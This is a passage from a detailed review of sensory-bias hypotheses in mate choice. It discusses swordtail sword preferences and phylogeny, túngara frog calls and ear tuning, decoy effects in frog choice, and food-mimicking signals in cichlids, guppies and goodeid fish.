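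The body-size explanation fits the green swordtail well. Basolo (1998) found that females of that species prefer larger bodies and longer swords to a similar degree. But *Priapella olmecae* females showed no preference for larger bodies, and they responded significantly more strongly to sword length than to body size. Basolo concluded that an ancestral bias for body size could not by itself explain their preference for swords. This is a difficulty for Ord's account, since *Priapella* is the evidence for what the ancestors preferred. A bias for a long outline might reconcile these results if females judge length and pay little attention to bulk. Repeating the enlarged-male test with *Priapella* would show whether they do.

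In *Male biases for male characteristics in females* (2001), Basolo reported that male *P. olmecae* also prefer females with artificial swords. This preference looks like a general feature of how the species responds to other fish, since no *Priapella* of either sex has a sword. It also fits the correlated-effects hypothesis, in which females inherit a preference that evolved in males. Male green swordtails, however, discriminated against sworded females. Only males have swords in that species, so a male may mistake a sworded female for another male.

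### The tree that put the sword first

When Basolo began this work, the accepted tree of *Xiphophorus*, based largely on anatomy, placed the platyfish on the earliest branches and the swordtails together on a later one. If that tree was right, the ancestor of the genus had no sword, and the swordtails evolved one after the platyfish had split off. Platyfish females would then have inherited a preference for swords even though no male in their lineage had ever had one.

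In 1994, Meyer, Morrissey and Schartl pointed out in *Recurrent origin of a sexually selected trait in Xiphophorus fishes* that the existing tree was partly circular. Four of the seven features that united the swordtails were features of the sword itself, so the tree partly assumed what biologists were using it to test. They built a new tree from 1,284 bases of DNA, covering all 22 species then recognised. The northern swordtails came out on the earliest branch, and the platyfish were closest to the southern swordtails. This arrangement suggested that platyfish descended from fish with swords.

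Meyer and colleagues concluded that the ancestor of the genus was more likely to have had a sword than not. They also cited experiments in which hormone treatment made the tail fins of some platyfish grow longer, which they took as a sign that these fish still carry genes for a sword. If so, female platyfish may have inherited their preference from ancestors whose males had swords.

A history with a sworded ancestor required only one fewer evolutionary change than a history with a swordless one under all three ways of scoring the sword. Scoring it as simply present or absent gave four changes against five. Meyer and colleagues also tried two methods that distinguished short extensions from long ones, which gave nine against ten and six against seven.

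### What counts as a sword

All of these counts depend on giving some weight to the short, colourless protrusions of *X. xiphidium* and *X. andersi*. Meyer and colleagues had reasons for doing so. They reported that experts on the genus generally call any extension of the lower tail fin a sword, and that these two species have extensions as long as those of some fish that everyone calls swordtails.

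Basolo objected that the females she tested had preferred a long, coloured, striped structure. A protrusion lacks most of those features, and no one had shown that females like it. She traced each feature separately on Meyer and colleagues' own tree and found that the long rays and the upper stripe were more likely to have evolved several times within the genus than to have been inherited from its ancestor. Either history was possible for the lower stripe and the colour. John Wiens and Molly Morris raised a similar objection in 1996. When they counted only coloured extensions as swords, they reconstructed a swordless ancestor.

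A simplified version of the tree that biologists now accept shows the effect of the definition. In this tree, the southern swordtails split off first, and the northern swordtails are the closest relatives of the platyfish. The example also assumes that *X. andersi* is the first branch among the platyfish, as Meyer and colleagues found. The fish outside the genus have no swords. A few northern swordtails have lost theirs, but those losses add the same number of changes to both histories.

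| What counts as a sword | Changes if the ancestor of the genus had a sword | Changes if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Only a long, coloured sword | 2 | 2 |
| Any extension, including a protrusion | 3 | 4 |

If only full swords count, either the ancestor gained a sword and the platyfish lost it, or the southern and northern swordtails each gained one separately. Both histories take two changes. If protrusions also count as swords, *X. andersi* has one, so the first platyfish must have had one too. The history with a sworded ancestor then takes one gain, one loss after *X. andersi* branched off, and a second gain in *X. xiphidium*. If the ancestor had no sword, one more gain is needed. So the one-step advantage that Meyer and colleagues found for a sworded ancestor depends on counting protrusions as swords.

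The two histories need not be equally likely when only full swords count, since a sword may be easier to lose than to evolve. Preising, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament*, count four losses in the genus, three of them among the northern swordtails. One of the three happened in *X. continens*, a small, plain species whose closest relative, *X. montezumae*, is among the most heavily ornamented in the genus. The fourth is the disputed loss in platyfish, which cannot serve as evidence here, but the other three show that losing a sword is not rare.

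Some details favour two separate origins of the sword. Basolo notes that the outer part of the upper stripe grows inwards from the tip of the sword in some species and outwards from the middle in others, and that the fin rays branch differently in northern and southern swordtails. A preference shared by all the females would also make two origins more likely, since any male who happened to grow a sword would have a mating advantage, and parsimony does not account for this effect.

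In 2013, some of the biologists behind the 1994 tree repeated the analysis with all 26 species and more genes. They used maximum likelihood, a method that estimates how readily a trait changes and then compares the probabilities of different ancestral states. It favored an ancestor with a sword, with a relative likelihood above 0.9, under every definition of a sword they tried with it. Parsimony was still inconclusive under some definitions. A sworded ancestor now looks more likely than a swordless one, but less certain than the likelihood figures suggest, because they depend on a simple model in which swords are gained and lost at the same rate.

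### What the genomes added

Du, Ricci and colleagues (2024), in *Phylogenomic analyses of all species of swordtail fishes (genus Xiphophorus)*, assembled genomes for every described species and three undescribed ones. Their main tree, built from about 342 million aligned bases, groups the platyfish with the northern swordtails. A tree built from mitochondrial DNA, which fish inherit from their mothers, groups them with the southern swordtails instead. In both trees, the platyfish lie between two groups of swordtails, so the disagreement does not affect the argument about the sword.

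The genomes also explain why the 1994 tree placed a southern swordtail, *X. clemenciae*, among the platyfish. Du and colleagues found that its ancestors were hybrids. Its mitochondria come from the platyfish side, but most of the rest of its genome comes from southern swordtails. Two of the three DNA sequences in the 1994 study were mitochondrial, so its tree implied that *X. clemenciae* had regained a sword its ancestors had lost. Correcting this placement lowers both of the study's counts by one and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

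Hybridization is common throughout the genus, so a species can acquire genes from a neighbour, and the history of the sword may differ from the history of the species that carry it. Preising and colleagues checked whether *X. continens* had become small and plain by acquiring genes from other small swordtails, and found little sign of it. Nobody can yet make the equivalent check for the sword, because its genes are not known for certain. Earlier studies that mapped the trait and followed fin growth identified two candidates, *kcnh8* and *sp8*. Du and colleagues found no change in the protein made by either gene that matched the presence or absence of a sword. They think a change in how *kcnh8* is regulated is the more likely cause, since this gene also works in nerve cells and a damaged protein would do harm there.

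Du and colleagues concluded from the tree that the sword evolved before the platyfish did, and that platyfish males lost it while females kept the preference for it. They call this pattern "not compatible" with the pre-existing bias hypothesis.

Other biologists have drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same tree. In *Phylogenomics Reveals Extensive Reticulate Evolution In Xiphophorus Fishes*, Cui, Schumer and colleagues (2013) had already reexamined the history of the sword using a tree built from genomic data that allowed for hybridization. Their tree contained the same three main groups, and Ord cites their work as support for Basolo's original claim that the preference came first. The disagreement therefore has little to do with the shape of the tree inside the genus, and more to do with whether one looks outside it.

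### Evidence from outside the genus

Du and colleagues' argument weakens the platyfish evidence. If the ancestor of the genus had a sword, the fact that all twelve of Basolo's females preferred males with swords no longer shows that the preference came before the sword.

Evidence from *Priapella* can still support a preference older than the sword, even if every early *Xiphophorus* male had one. The *Priapella* lineage split off before the first *Xiphophorus* lived, and its males have neither a sword nor any of its parts. If females of both genera inherited their preference from a common ancestor, the preference came before the sword. Placing the sword at the base of *Xiphophorus* only moves its origin back to between the split from *Priapella* and the first split within *Xiphophorus*. Basolo made this argument in 1996, and it holds on any of the proposed trees of the genus. It is therefore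 too strong to call the pattern within *Xiphophorus* "not compatible" with a pre-existing bias, because the pattern fails to support such a bias but does not rule it out.

One way to resist the *Priapella* evidence is to suppose that the ancestors of *Priapella* had swords too. Meyer and colleagues hinted at this, noting that sword-like tails occur in a species of molly and occasionally in wild guppies, so swords might be very old. Basolo replied that these structures are rare, scattered across the family and built differently from a true sword, and that no fish in the family other than swordtails has a complete one. Her reply is persuasive, but swordtail lineages lose their swords easily, so the absence of swords elsewhere is slightly weaker evidence that the ancestors lacked them.

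The other explanation is that *Priapella* and *Xiphophorus* evolved the preference separately. This requires two changes, while common inheritance requires only one, so parsimony favours inheritance. But the count changes when other genera are included.

In *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, Basolo (2002) tested *Heterandria bimaculata*, a swordless species from a genus closely related to *Xiphophorus*. Females preferred males without swords, and sword length did not affect their choice. This shows that females in this family do not automatically prefer anything new or conspicuous on a male's tail, and that a bias can work against a new ornament in one species while favouring it in a relative.

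Biologists are not sure whether *Heterandria* or *Priapella* is more closely related to *Xiphophorus*, and the answer affects what *Heterandria*'s dislike of swords implies about the order of events. If *Priapella* is closer, *Heterandria* branched off earlier, and its dislike does not affect the argument that the preference came before the sword, since the preference could have evolved afterwards in the common ancestor of *Priapella* and *Xiphophorus*. If *Heterandria* is closer, either an old preference disappeared in *Heterandria*, or *Priapella* and *Xiphophorus* each evolved one. Both histories require two changes, so parsimony does not favor either.

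Mollies (*Poecilia*) may break this tie, because they are more distantly related to *Xiphophorus* than either *Priapella* or *Heterandria* is. In *Pre-existing biases for swords in mollies (Poecilia)*, Makowicz, Tanner and colleagues (2016) tested several species and found that females of *P. latipunctata*, the Tamesi molly, prefer males with swords, which their own males lack. If mollies, *Priapella* and *Xiphophorus* inherited the preference from a common ancestor, it evolved once and was lost once, in *Heterandria*. Separate origins would require three gains. Makowicz and colleagues concluded that the bias goes back nearly to the base of the family.

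It may be too simple to conclude that the preference came before the sword. Makowicz and colleagues studied the Amazon molly, *P. formosa*, an all-female species of hybrid origin that needs sperm from males of other species. They found that its preference varied between populations, matching that of whichever species lived alongside. A preference that shifts this easily is a poor guide to what an ancestor liked many millions of years ago. The same concern applies to *Priapella*, whose preference for swords has differed in strength from the green swordtail's since the two lineages split.

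The preference probably came before the sword. Basolo began with the platyfish, but the case now depends on one species of *Priapella*, with support from the mollies. It also depends on the assumption that the preferences of living females are some guide to those of their distant ancestors.

### What would decide it

The cheapest useful experiment would be to test the other four species of *Priapella* and more species of *Heterandria*, using the same swords and procedure for all of them. Basolo warned that her methods varied between species, so her results may not be strictly comparable. Testing more species would help more than using larger samples. If females of most *Priapella* species prefer swords, the finding in *P. olmecae* is unlikely to be peculiar to that species, but if the species are divided, the argument that the preference came before the sword weakens.

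A reliable tree of the genera around *Xiphophorus* would now be more useful than another tree of the genus itself, because it would show whether *Heterandria*, which dislikes swords, branches outside the group being compared or within it. Du and colleagues' genomes do not show this because they include only one species from outside the genus, *Priapella lacandonae*.

Experimenters should also test smaller swords. The preference for a long, brightly coloured sword is well established, but the first swords would have had to be smaller and duller. Offering *Priapella* females a choice between a plain tail and a tail with a short, colourless protrusion would test whether the bias could have helped the first males with the beginnings of a sword. It would also show whether females treat a protrusion as a kind of sword, as Meyer and colleagues did.

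Genetics could show how many times the sword evolved. If northern and southern swordtails make their swords with the same inherited change in the same stretch of regulatory DNA, the sword probably arose once, and platyfish may still carry a disabled copy. If the changes differ, the two groups evolved their swords separately. Platyfish might then never have had swords, and their females' preference for them would again be evidence for a pre-existing bias.

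## Túngara frogs: calls matched to the female ear

Basolo's experiments with plastic swords showed which males female fish preferred, but not whether the preference arose in the eye or the brain. In the túngara frog, which lives in Mexico and Central and South America, biologists could measure the tuning of the female's ear, and the frog became the leading example of a signal matched to a sense organ. Later tests have supported this match much better than the claim that females liked the call before males produced it.

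### A call with an optional ending

The túngara frog is *Engystomops pustulosus*, called *Physalaemus pustulosus* in older papers. Males call in groups at night, and females move among them and choose a mate by his call. Every call starts with a *whine*, and the male may add one or more short notes called *chucks*. The frog's Panamanian name, "túngara", imitates a whine followed by two chucks.

The whine alone lets a female recognise a male of her species, but adding a chuck makes him much more attractive. Researchers usually test this by releasing a female between two loudspeakers and noting which one she approaches. In the largest set of results that Ron (2008) compiled in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, 3,135 of 3,662 females (86%) chose a whine with a chuck over a whine alone.

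Yet males often leave the chuck out. According to BioAcoustica's *Physalaemus pustulosus*, they seem reluctant to add chucks until rivals call or females prompt them. A female may draw more chucks from a male by bumping him and swimming away, leaping over him or splashing nearby. Males probably hold back because other animals are listening. Fringe-lipped bats hunt the frogs by their calls, and UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?* reports that both these bats and blood-sucking flies prefer calls with chucks, as female frogs do.

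### The argument from the ear

Two organs in a frog's inner ear detect the call. The *amphibian papilla* responds to low pitches and picks up the whine, while the *basilar papilla* responds to higher pitches and picks up much of the chuck. Each organ is most sensitive to a particular pitch, which biologists find by playing tones and recording the auditory system's responses.

Ryan, Fox, Wilczynski and colleagues (1990), in *Sexual selection for sensory exploitation in the frog Physalaemus pustulosus*, compared the túngara frog with a relative from Ecuador, now called *Engystomops coloradorum*, whose males make no chucks. The basilar papilla was most sensitive near 2,200 hertz in both species. *E. coloradorum* could not have evolved this tuning to hear its own males' chucks, so the simplest explanation is that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. When túngara males began to add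 chucks, females' ears would already have been sensitive to the sound.

The tuning could also explain why females prefer lower-pitched chucks. In an interview, *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990* (Sridhar 2017), Ryan describes how the team worked this out. He recorded the calls of 54 males, Walter Wilczynski measured the frogs' hearing, and James Fox simulated how strongly different chucks would stimulate it. Stimulation dropped only a little for chucks somewhat below the ear's best pitch, but more for chucks above it. Ron's later measurements fit this. The upper peak of túngara calls averaged about 2,550 hertz and the ear's best pitch was about 2,130 hertz, so a lower chuck would usually be closer to the ear's best pitch.

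The túngara frog's closest relative is *E. petersi*, but Ryan had heard that some of its populations made complex calls and others did not. He could not tell whether the two species had inherited the chuck or evolved it separately, so he chose *E. coloradorum*, which belongs to a branch of the family where males had no chucks.

The tuning of a female's ear shows only what she hears well, so Ryan and Stanley Rand also tested what females prefer by adding synthetic chucks to the calls of *E. coloradorum* males. Females preferred the altered calls, although males of their species did not make chucks. Because of this result, Basolo regarded the frogs as the only case to meet all four of her criteria by 1996: túngara females preferred the chuck, its absence appeared to be ancestral, females of a chuckless species preferred it too, and a measured bias in one sense organ predicted the direction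 of the preference.

Several leading evolutionary biologists received the idea coolly. Ryan recalls John Maynard Smith saying in a lecture that he was not sure what to think of it, and W. D. Hamilton telling a discussion group that he saw little in it. Paul Sherman of Cornell University criticised it in print. Ryan thinks Sherman took it as an attack on adaptation, since the idea treats a preference as a by-product of how the animal's senses work. Ryan sees no conflict, because some biases of a brain that evolved for many tasks will also affect mating.

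### Testing more species

Until 2008, the claim that the preference was ancestral rested on tests of only two species of *Engystomops*, a genus of about ten. Santiago Ron tested females of three more species whose males make no chucks: *E. coloradorum*, *E. randi* and an undescribed species he called *E.* sp. D. Each female heard two versions of a call from a male of her own species, identical except that one ended with a single túngara chuck. He also checked that females would approach their own species' call rather than white noise, and nearly all did.

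Ron then combined his results with earlier tests of *E. pustulosus*, three populations of *E. petersi*, and *Physalaemus enesefae*, a species outside the genus.

| Frogs tested | Do males make chucks? | Females that chose the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| *E. pustulosus* (túngara frog) | yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | no | 15 of 22 (68%) |
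| *E. petersi*, La Selva | no | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *E. coloradorum* | no | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *E.* sp. D | no | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| *E. randi* | no | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | no | 12 of 27 (44%) |

Only the two populations with chucks showed a statistically significant preference for them. *E. randi* females significantly preferred the call without a chuck. Ron mapped the results onto a tree built from mitochondrial DNA and inferred that the common ancestor of the genus had neither the chuck nor the preference. A separate test favoured a model in which the two had evolved together. He concluded that Fisher's process or selection for good genes could explain the chuck, and that the best-known account of sensory exploitation in these frogs lacked support.

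His result for *E. coloradorum* contradicts the earlier one, although both came from the same population. The number of chucks may explain the difference. Ryan and Rand added three chucks to each *E. coloradorum* call, which nearly doubles its energy, while Ron added one, which raises it by 29%. Frogs tend to prefer calls with more energy. That preference is itself a receiver bias, so the earlier experiment may still have revealed something that males could exploit. But it would be a bias towards more sound of any kind, and would have little to do with the ear's sensitivity near 2,200 hertz. Ron's experiment is also the fairer test of how chucks began, since the first males to make them probably did not start with three.

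The single-chuck test is weak because its samples are small. If 11 of 20 females choose the chuck, the share in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. That range excludes a preference as strong as the túngara frog's but not a mild one. The scoring makes this worse, because Ron counted a preference as present only if it was statistically significant. Both chuckless populations of *E. petersi* were therefore scored as having no preference, even though 26 of their 40 females chose the chuck.

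He was aware of the problem and ran a second reconstruction using the percentages themselves. It estimated that 53% of females preferred a chuck in the ancestor of the whole genus, which amounts to indifference, and 81% in the ancestor of the branch that contains *E. pustulosus* and *E. petersi*. So the preference may have come before the chuck within that branch, provided the chuck did not arise in the branch's common ancestor. The data are not enough to tell whether it did, so, as with the water mites, the trait and the response may have appeared on the same stretch of the tree.

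Ron also tested how much his conclusion depended on species that nobody had studied. Twenty times, he randomly assigned each of them a preference or no preference. The result was ambiguous every time, with an average probability of 0.485 that the ancestor of the genus had the preference. The later tests do not support an ancestral preference for chucks, but they do not exclude one either. Ron still found no support for an ancestral preference when he replaced his own result for *E. coloradorum* with Ryan and Rand's, so the lack of support does not depend on which result is used for that species.

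### Does the ear predict the choice?

The claim about tuning has more support. In Ron's comparison, the basilar papilla was most sensitive between about 2,130 and 2,260 hertz in five of six species, and at about 2,550 hertz in *E. randi*. One of the five, *P. enesefae*, is the species from outside the genus, and the upper peak of its males' call is far lower, at about 880 hertz. Tuning near 2,200 hertz therefore probably predates the chuck, and in at least one species it did not evolve to match the male's call.

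But the ear's tuning poorly predicts which females like chucks. If chucks are attractive because they stimulate the basilar papilla, calls with chucks should contain more sound in its range than calls without them. Ron found no such difference across the species. The whine of *E. coloradorum* has 38% of its energy above 1,500 hertz, the lower limit of that range, whereas the complex call of the Yasuní frogs has only 13%. Adding a chuck also gave *E. randi* females more sound to hear but made the call less attractive to them.

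These measurements also cast some doubt on Basolo's fourth criterion. She wrote that *E. coloradorum* males do not call near 2,200 hertz, but Ron found that the upper peak of their calls averaged 2,204 hertz, almost exactly where their females' ears are most sensitive. He chose calls with an optional high-pitched ending for this comparison, so the match may not hold for every call. Still, if males have long used such endings, the females' tuning is less clearly independent of courtship than was assumed in 1990.

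When Sridhar asked Ryan in 2016 whether the main findings of the 1990 paper still held, he said they did, and pointed to a review he had written with Molly Cummings that covered a couple of hundred supportive studies. Those studies bear on whether sensory biases matter across animals, but offer little evidence on whether the ancestor of these frogs liked chucks. In 1990 the team wrote that nobody had reported a mechanism that overrides the ear's bias when females choose by pitch. Ryan said he would now put this differently, because females of some frog species attend much more to timing, such as the rate of pulses in a call.

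His group has also tested túngara females for latent preferences by adding sounds that no male makes to the whine. Many of these sounds were as attractive as chucks. This shows that a male could win matings with various new endings, as a receiver-first account predicts. It is weaker evidence that the preference came before the chuck, because the females already liked chucks and may have responded to the new sounds for the same reason.

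Biologists still use the original account. *From neurons to novelty* (Brand and Coleman, 2025), a review of the neuroscience of courtship, presents the chuck as an example of males evolving a call to match hearing that females already had. That is a reasonable description of the ear, but swordtails are now the better standard example of a preference older than the trait.

### A preference that depends on what else is on offer

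Females may also have biases in how they compare males, which could affect their choices even if they hear every call perfectly. Bateson and Healy (2005) raised this possibility in *Comparative evaluation and its implications for mate choice*, drawing on research showing that people's preferences can change, and even reverse, when the set of alternatives changes. In the *decoy effect*, for example, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose one of the original options over the other.

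Lea and Ryan (2015), in *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs*, tested for the decoy effect in female túngara frogs. They simulated three males whose calls differed in attractiveness and repetition rate. Science News' *Decoy switches frogs' mating call preference* describes one call as the fastest to repeat, another as intermediate in both tone and speed, and the decoy as low-pitched, which females usually like, but slow.

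In one version of the experiment, all three loudspeakers stood on the floor. In the other, the decoy played from the ceiling, where a female could hear it but not reach it. The published data, as Natenzon (2015) tabulated them in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, are these:

| Calls on offer | Females | Chose fast | Chose intermediate | Chose slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
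| Fast and intermediate | 118 | 63% | 37% | – |
| Fast and slow | 90 | 69% | – | 31% |
| Intermediate and slow | 90 | – | 84% | 16% |
| All three on the floor | 40 | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| All three, slow call out of reach | 79 | 39% | 61% | – |

In pairs, females preferred the fast call to the intermediate one and both to the slow one. Models of mate choice borrowed from economics the standard assumption that adding a third option does not change the relative strength of preference between the other two. If that were true here, the 83% of females who did not choose the slow call in the floor test would have split 63 to 37, so about 52% of all females would have chosen the fast call and 31% the intermediate one. Instead, 55% chose the intermediate call.

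The ceiling result is harder to explain without a change in preference. A decoy on the floor attracts some females, and it might draw them mainly from the fast call. A decoy on the ceiling draws none away, yet most females still switched to the intermediate call. Why Evolution Is True's *Decoy calls unexpectedly change a frog's mate preference* (2015), a detailed account of the study, notes that the fast call's lead in the two-call test was significant with the ceiling set-up but not with the floor set-up. The decoy therefore created a preference in the floor experiment and reversed an existing one in the ceiling experiment. The different results for the same two calls also suggest that the frogs' basic preference between them was not very firm.

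The same account raises the possibility that females simply hear one call more clearly when the decoy is playing. Science News reports that the researchers played the calls in succession, which makes it less likely that the decoy drowned out the fast call. The simpler interpretation is that females heard the same two calls as before and weighed them differently.

### Is the frog making a mistake?

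Lea and Ryan called the choices irrational in the economist's sense. The economist Paulo Natenzon replied that a female could make the same choices if she ranks males consistently but hears too little of each to be sure of the ranking. His argument depends on some pairs of calls being easier to compare than others. Females made the fewest errors between the intermediate and slow calls, choosing the inferior one 16% of the time. They erred 31% of the time between the fast and slow calls, even though the difference in value should be larger. Natenzon's explanation is that the intermediate and slow calls were more alike, and similar options are easier to rank when the difference in value is the same.

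Suppose a female can tell only that the intermediate call is better than the slow one. Three rankings of the calls remain possible:

- fast, intermediate, slow
- intermediate, fast, slow
- intermediate, slow, fast

The intermediate call is best in two of the three cases, so it is the sensible choice until the female learns more about the fast call. The decoy has given her useful information about the intermediate call but not about the fast one.

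Natenzon did not fit a model to the data, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large enough. Suppose a female is certain that the intermediate call beats the slow one, and judges the other two pairs as accurately as in the two-call tests, 63% and 69% of the time. If she picks the call most likely to be the best, she will choose the fast one only when she judges it better than both of the others. If those judgements are independent, that happens 0.63 × 0.69, or about 43%, of the time, compared with the 39% observed with the decoy on the ceiling. The agreement is partly luck, because other assumptions about what she is trying to maximise give different figures, but the calculation shows that a female can reverse her preference without being confused.

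In UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* (2015), Amanda Lea suggests that females use a cruder rule, such as avoiding the extreme option, because predators force them to choose quickly and such a rule might do better than choosing at random. Both explanations fit the data, and neither requires that females lose out on average. Greenfieldboyce (2015) reports that other researchers have found the decoy effect in hummingbirds, bees and even a slime mould choosing where to grow. A slime mould has no brain, so the effect probably does not depend on a particular kind of nervous system.

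A rule that works well on average can still be open to exploitation. The female in Natenzon's model does well if the males she hears are a random sample. But a male who could choose his neighbours might gain by calling beside one who makes him more attractive, as Lea and Ryan suggested. Lea planned to test whether males do. The decoy effect in frogs is a receiver bias that males could exploit, but they have not been shown to do so, and no signal is known to have evolved because of it.

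### Do people prefer the same calls?

If receiver biases come from basic features of hearing, distantly related animals might share some of them. James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) tested this with an online game in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*. They collected 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species of insects, frogs, birds and mammals. Earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals preferred. The researchers then asked 4,196 people which sound they liked more and received 48,567 answers.

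Across all pairs, people chose the sound the animals preferred 54.0% of the time, which is on the border of statistical significance. Agreement rose to 56.4% where the animals preferred one sound by at least two to one, and to 59.5% where they preferred it by at least three to one. People also answered 51 milliseconds faster, on average, when they agreed with the animals.

People agreed with the animals 56.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure is low partly because people were inconsistent. When participants heard the same pair twice, they made the same choice only 63% of the time. If the two answers were independent, a typical participant would pick her own favourite no more than about 75% of the time, so even a perfect match between human and animal tastes would give only about 75% agreement. The observed agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance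 to that maximum.

The effect also varies a great deal between pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the main figure is narrow (55.8% to 57.0%) because it draws on so many answers. The statistical test of the same result gave much weaker evidence (z = 2.3, P = 0.02), probably because it allows for differences between pairs, and people agreed strongly with the animals on some pairs and disagreed on others. For claims about animal sounds in general, the relevant sample is the 110 pairs from 16 species.

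People agreed with the animals most clearly about lower-pitched frog calls and added ornaments such as trills, clicks and chucks. They also shared crickets' preference for ancestral chirps over recently evolved purrs. They showed no significant agreement about sounds that differed mainly in rate. They tended to disagree with zebra finches, preferring the songs of males that had grown up without a tutor to those of males that had learned their song. James and colleagues found no single acoustic feature that predicted the choices of both people and animals. Neither experience with animal sounds nor musical expertise made a significant difference, but people who spent more time listening to music agreed with the animals slightly more often.

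These results support the idea that some biases in processing sound are widespread. People did not evolve to choose among frogs, so their liking for chucks cannot have evolved in response to male frogs. Ryan, who took part in the study, attributes the overlap to features of the nervous system that many animals have inherited. James and colleagues also allow for convergence, in which lineages arrive at similar preferences independently. A comparison between people and 16 distant species cannot distinguish the two explanations.

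The human result also cannot fill the gap in the frogs' own history. People and túngara frogs both like added chucks, but *E. randi* females avoid them, even though they are much more closely related to túngara frogs than people are. Any general bias towards such sounds is weak enough for a single species to lose or reverse it.

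## Imitating food and eggs: fish, cockroaches and sundews

Biologists can only guess what the preferences of female swordtails and túngara frogs were originally for. Other signals resemble something specific that the receiver needs, usually food, which makes it easier to ask what the receiver loses by responding. It may miss a real meal, or be eaten if the sender is a predator. These losses should favour receivers that are harder to fool, and senders may then change their signals.

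### Egg-spots on cichlid fins

The haplochromines are at least 1,500 species of African cichlid fish. In nearly all of them the male has *egg-spots* on his anal fin, yellow to reddish dots with a transparent ring around each. The female broods her eggs in her mouth, picking them up as soon as she has laid them. The male then shows her his fin, and she snatches at the spots, which brings her mouth close to the opening where he releases sperm. Wolfgang Wickler proposed that the spots are dummy eggs that attract her and help the male fertilise the clutch.

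Biologists dispute this, because the spots often differ from the species' real eggs in size, shape and colour, and males still fertilise eggs after experimenters remove their spots. In *A Sensory Bias Has Triggered the Evolution of Egg-Spots in Cichlid Fishes*, Egger, Klaefiger and colleagues (2011) asked instead whether females liked such spots before males had them. They tested *Pseudocrenilabrus multicolor*, a haplochromine from an early branch whose males lack egg-spots and presumably never had them. They showed each of twenty females two animated photographs of a male on a computer screen, identical except that one had an egg-spot covering less than 1% of the male's side. Females spent more time in front of the spotted male (p = 0.015) and followed his movements more often (p = 0.029).

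Females of this species do treat such images as fish, since in an earlier trial they preferred a picture of their own species to one of another. But the spot was also a new mark, and the experiment did not include a male with a blue or green spot. In a second experiment, which partly fills this gap, Egger and colleagues showed five coloured dots to cichlids from many East African lineages and counted their pecks. All four haplochromines tested in the field preferred yellow, orange or red, and so did most species from older lineages. Of the three exceptions, one pecked green 30 times and orange 29 times, and the other two hardly pecked at all. The team then reconstructed the history of the preference on a tree of the group and estimated that it is older than the haplochromines.

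Males shared the bias, and so did species that lay small, dull eggs on rocks or sand, though neither has much reason to look for large orange eggs of its own. Egger and colleagues therefore think the bias is for food rich in carotenoids, the yellow-to-red pigments found in shrimps, algae and other fishes' eggs. If so, the likeness to the female's own eggs may be partly accidental.

However, animals that are drawn to a colour do not find every patch of it attractive. Male *P. multicolor* have a red fringe on the same fin, and females paid no attention when the researchers removed it, although they readily pecked at red dots. The shape or position of the mark may also matter.

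The female probably loses little by snatching at a spot, since doing so brings sperm to eggs she has already laid. The disadvantage to the male is more obvious, because fish cannot make the carotenoids used in the spots and have to get them from food.

### Guppies and orange fruit

In most guppy populations, females prefer males with larger or more intense orange spots. Rodd, Hughes and colleagues (2002), in *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference*, noticed that guppies in Trinidad rush to eat the orange fruit of the cabrehash tree, a rare source of sugar and protein, when it falls into their streams. If guppies evolved to notice the fruit, females might prefer orange males as a side effect.

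The researchers first laid painted discs on leaves at the bottom of streams and watched each for five minutes. Across eight sites, adult females pecked the orange disc 117 times, the red one 68 times, and the black, green and yellow ones 13 times in total. Males also pecked almost exclusively at orange and red. The hypothesis predicts this, because an attraction to food should not be limited to the sex that chooses mates.

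They then compared 149 laboratory-raised guppies descended from six wild populations. Because all the fish grew up in the same conditions, differences between populations were probably inherited. A separate test measured each population's preference for orange males by letting females choose between males raised on diets with more or less carotenoid. In populations where females pecked more at the orange disc, females also preferred orange males more strongly. Differences in pecking accounted for 94% of the variation in preference between populations (p = 0.0004).

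This evidence is weaker than the reported figures imply. The six populations came from three rivers, two from each, and Rodd and colleagues plotted each population's difference from the average for its river. The differences for two populations from the same river are therefore nearly equal and opposite, so the six points amount to about three independent comparisons. Allowing for this raises the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance to about 0.03. The males' pecks also correlated with the females' mating preference, accounting for 74% of the variation, but the same correction raises the probability of that correlation arising by chance from 0.02 to about 0.14.

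A correlation also cannot show which preference came first. Fisher's process could have strengthened the preference for orange males in some populations and, because the same genes may affect both, the attraction to orange objects as well. Rodd and colleagues consider it more plausible that the attraction to orange food came first. In one population, Tripp Trace, females apparently do not prefer orange males but are still strongly attracted to orange discs, which is hard to explain if the attraction to discs is a by-product of mate choice.

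The evidence from males is less clear. Populations whose females pecked more at orange did not have males with more orange on their bodies (r = −0.05), although a modest link could easily go undetected with only six populations. Related species give mixed evidence. Females of two molly species preferred males of their own species that happened to have an orange patch on the dorsal fin, in one case because of a tumour. Yet females of *Poecilia picta*, whose males do have orange spots, showed no preference for them. Rodd and colleagues suggest that the bias is widespread in the genus but disappears where the conditions that favour it, such as scarce orange fruit, no longer hold. They would add to Basolo's criteria that a preference that came from foraging should occur only where foraging conditions support it.

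### Tails that look like worms

Fish that only peck at an orange disc lose a few seconds. The harm from such responses is easier to see in the Goodeinae, a group of live-bearing fish from central Mexico. In several species the male's tail ends in a yellow band that looks like a wriggling worm or insect larva when he moves. The band may have evolved independently at least six times.

In 2005 Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez compared three fish species whose males have conspicuous bands, one with a faint band and two with none. They used nail varnish to paint bands on males that lacked them. Females of all six species spent more time near males with conspicuous bands, so the preference appears to have evolved before the band.

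To test whether the tail band also looks like food, researchers put live fish in small boxes with only their tails sticking out, and rocked the boxes with a motor. They then showed a banded tail and a plain one to fish that had not eaten for a day. In the species with faint bands or none, females and males bit at the banded tail at similar rates. *Characodon audax*, which has no band, attacked a banded tail before attacking a real damselfly larva of the same length.

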